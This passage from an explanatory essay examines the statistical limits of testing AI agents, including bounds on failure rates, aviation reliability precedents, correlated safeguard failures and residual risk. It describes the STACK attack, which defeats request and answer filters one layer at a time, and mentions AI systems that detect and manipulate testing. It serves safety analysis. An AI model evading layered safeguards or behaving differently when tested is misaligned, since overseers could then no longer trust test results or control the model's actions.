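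The 63% is the worst case that the test doesn't rule out, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. If every value of p had seemed equally likely before the test, the chance of a violation in the next 1,000 actions would be about 25%. To lower the worst case to 1%, the company would need about 300,000 clean actions.

A single violation in the test raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The company would probably fix the cause, but the fixed agent is a different system that has not yet passed any tests. Restarting the count after each fix can make testing take a long time, but including earlier tests assumes that the fix broke nothing else.

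The bound also holds only if testers notice every violation. If their detector catches a share d of violations at random, the bound becomes 3/(dn), so missing half the violations doubles it. If the detector never catches a certain kind of leak, the test provides no evidence of how often that kind occurs, however many actions it includes.

### Very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered systems that must not fail more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers.

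Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from how quickly failures became rarer as programmers fixed bugs. The other was to run several independently written versions of a program and choose the output by vote. They found that neither avoided the problem, because confirming the assumptions behind each would take about as much testing as the system itself.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if an observer starts with no particular opinion about a program's reliability, and the program then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is about 50%. Claiming much more than that requires other evidence, such as a proof or experience with very similar systems. They argued that such evidence helps but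 rarely justifies the extreme figures that designers wanted.

Testers can run many copies of an agent cheaply, which they can't do with aircraft. If 10,000 copies each took an action every ten seconds, they would complete 3 million actions in 50 minutes. A test of that size with no failures would put the failure rate below one in a million per action. That is much stronger than what most published tests show, and it would be good enough for many office tasks.

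But it applies only to conditions like those in the test. If ten thousand copies read the same 200 test emails, the company will learn a lot about how they handle those emails but very little about how they will handle the next one. The number of independent trials is then closer to 200 than to 3 million.

### Safeguards that fail together

If testing can't establish a very low miss rate for one safeguard, a company might combine several. The miss rates multiply only if the safeguards fail independently. In that case, two safeguards that each miss 1% of attacks would together let through one in 10,000.

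Two safeguards may not fail independently, even if separate teams build them without communicating, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose both safeguards catch every ordinary attack, but 2% of attacks are subtle and each safeguard misses half of those. Each safeguard then misses 1% of all attacks. If their misses on the subtle attacks are independent, 2% × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5%, of all attacks get past both, which is 50 times the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent across all attacks.

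In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of ordinary software fail independently. They had 27 programmers each write a program from the same specification, working separately, and ran each version on a million test cases. In 1,255 cases, two or more versions failed together, far more than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. This suggests that an agent and its monitor are less independent than they seem when bought from different suppliers, though the study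 didn't measure how often two safeguards miss the same attack.

An attacker can also defeat independent layers one at a time. McKenzie and colleagues tested this in *STACK* (2025) on a model with one filter for requests and another for answers. On a set of requests about catastrophic misuse, earlier attacks never succeeded. When the researchers developed a separate attack for each layer and combined them, 71% of attempts succeeded. Multiplying the layers' failure rates would have predicted almost none. The combined attack depended partly on learning which layer had blocked a request, so a company can make it harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocks the request.

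Even safeguards of different kinds, such as a language model and a fixed list of recipients, can fail for the same reason. If the office agent's instructions and the gate both take the release date from the company calendar, one wrong entry there will make both fail.

### Whether measured risk is enough

One argument for accepting measured residual risk is that no other field eliminates risk. Aviation regulators accept a risk of catastrophic failure in an aircraft system of around one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's safety regulator has treated a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as roughly the most that a worker should face, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Kaptein and colleagues point out that organisations have always aimed to keep the expected cost of violations within acceptable bounds. On this view, demanding zero risk from AI agents holds them to a standard that nothing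 else meets, including the employees they assist.

Structural guarantees leave a residual risk too, because their assumptions may turn out to be false.

But the statistics behind those older standards work because the conditions they describe are fairly stable and nobody is trying to cause failures. Unlike wind acting on an aircraft wing, an attacker looks for the weakest point in an agent and can repeat a successful attack thousands of times. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 on a fixed set of attacks could rise to nearly 100% once someone finds an attack that works.

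AI systems also change too fast for evidence about them to accumulate as it does for an aircraft part, which may stay in service for decades. Developers replace models within months. Each new model needs fresh tests, and so may an old model with new tools or instructions. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't guarantee it will keep meeting its standard against sabotage by AI systems, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testers can't assume it will act the same way in real use.

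The aviation comparison is also weaker than it looks. Aviation applies its one-in-a-billion figure to whole systems, but its main software standard, DO-178C, doesn't assign a failure rate to software. Instead, it requires developers to follow strict procedures for design, review and testing. Safety engineers have accepted measured risk where they could measure it, but they often decided they couldn't measure it for complex software.

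Testing is still useful despite these objections, which apply much more to failures caused by attacks than to accidental ones, such as an agent misreading a form. Realistic trials can estimate well how often accidental failures happen. For attacks, a better measure is how much effort skilled attackers need when they can adapt to the defence, though this compares systems rather than giving a reliable probability.

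A company can also use a structural limit to make a measured rate matter less. Suppose tests show that the office agent reveals something about the results in fewer than 1 in 1,000 outside emails. If the gate allows only 20 such emails before the release date, the chance of a leak through their text is at most about 2%. An attacker may raise the rate above 1 in 1,000, but the gate still allows no more than 20 emails.
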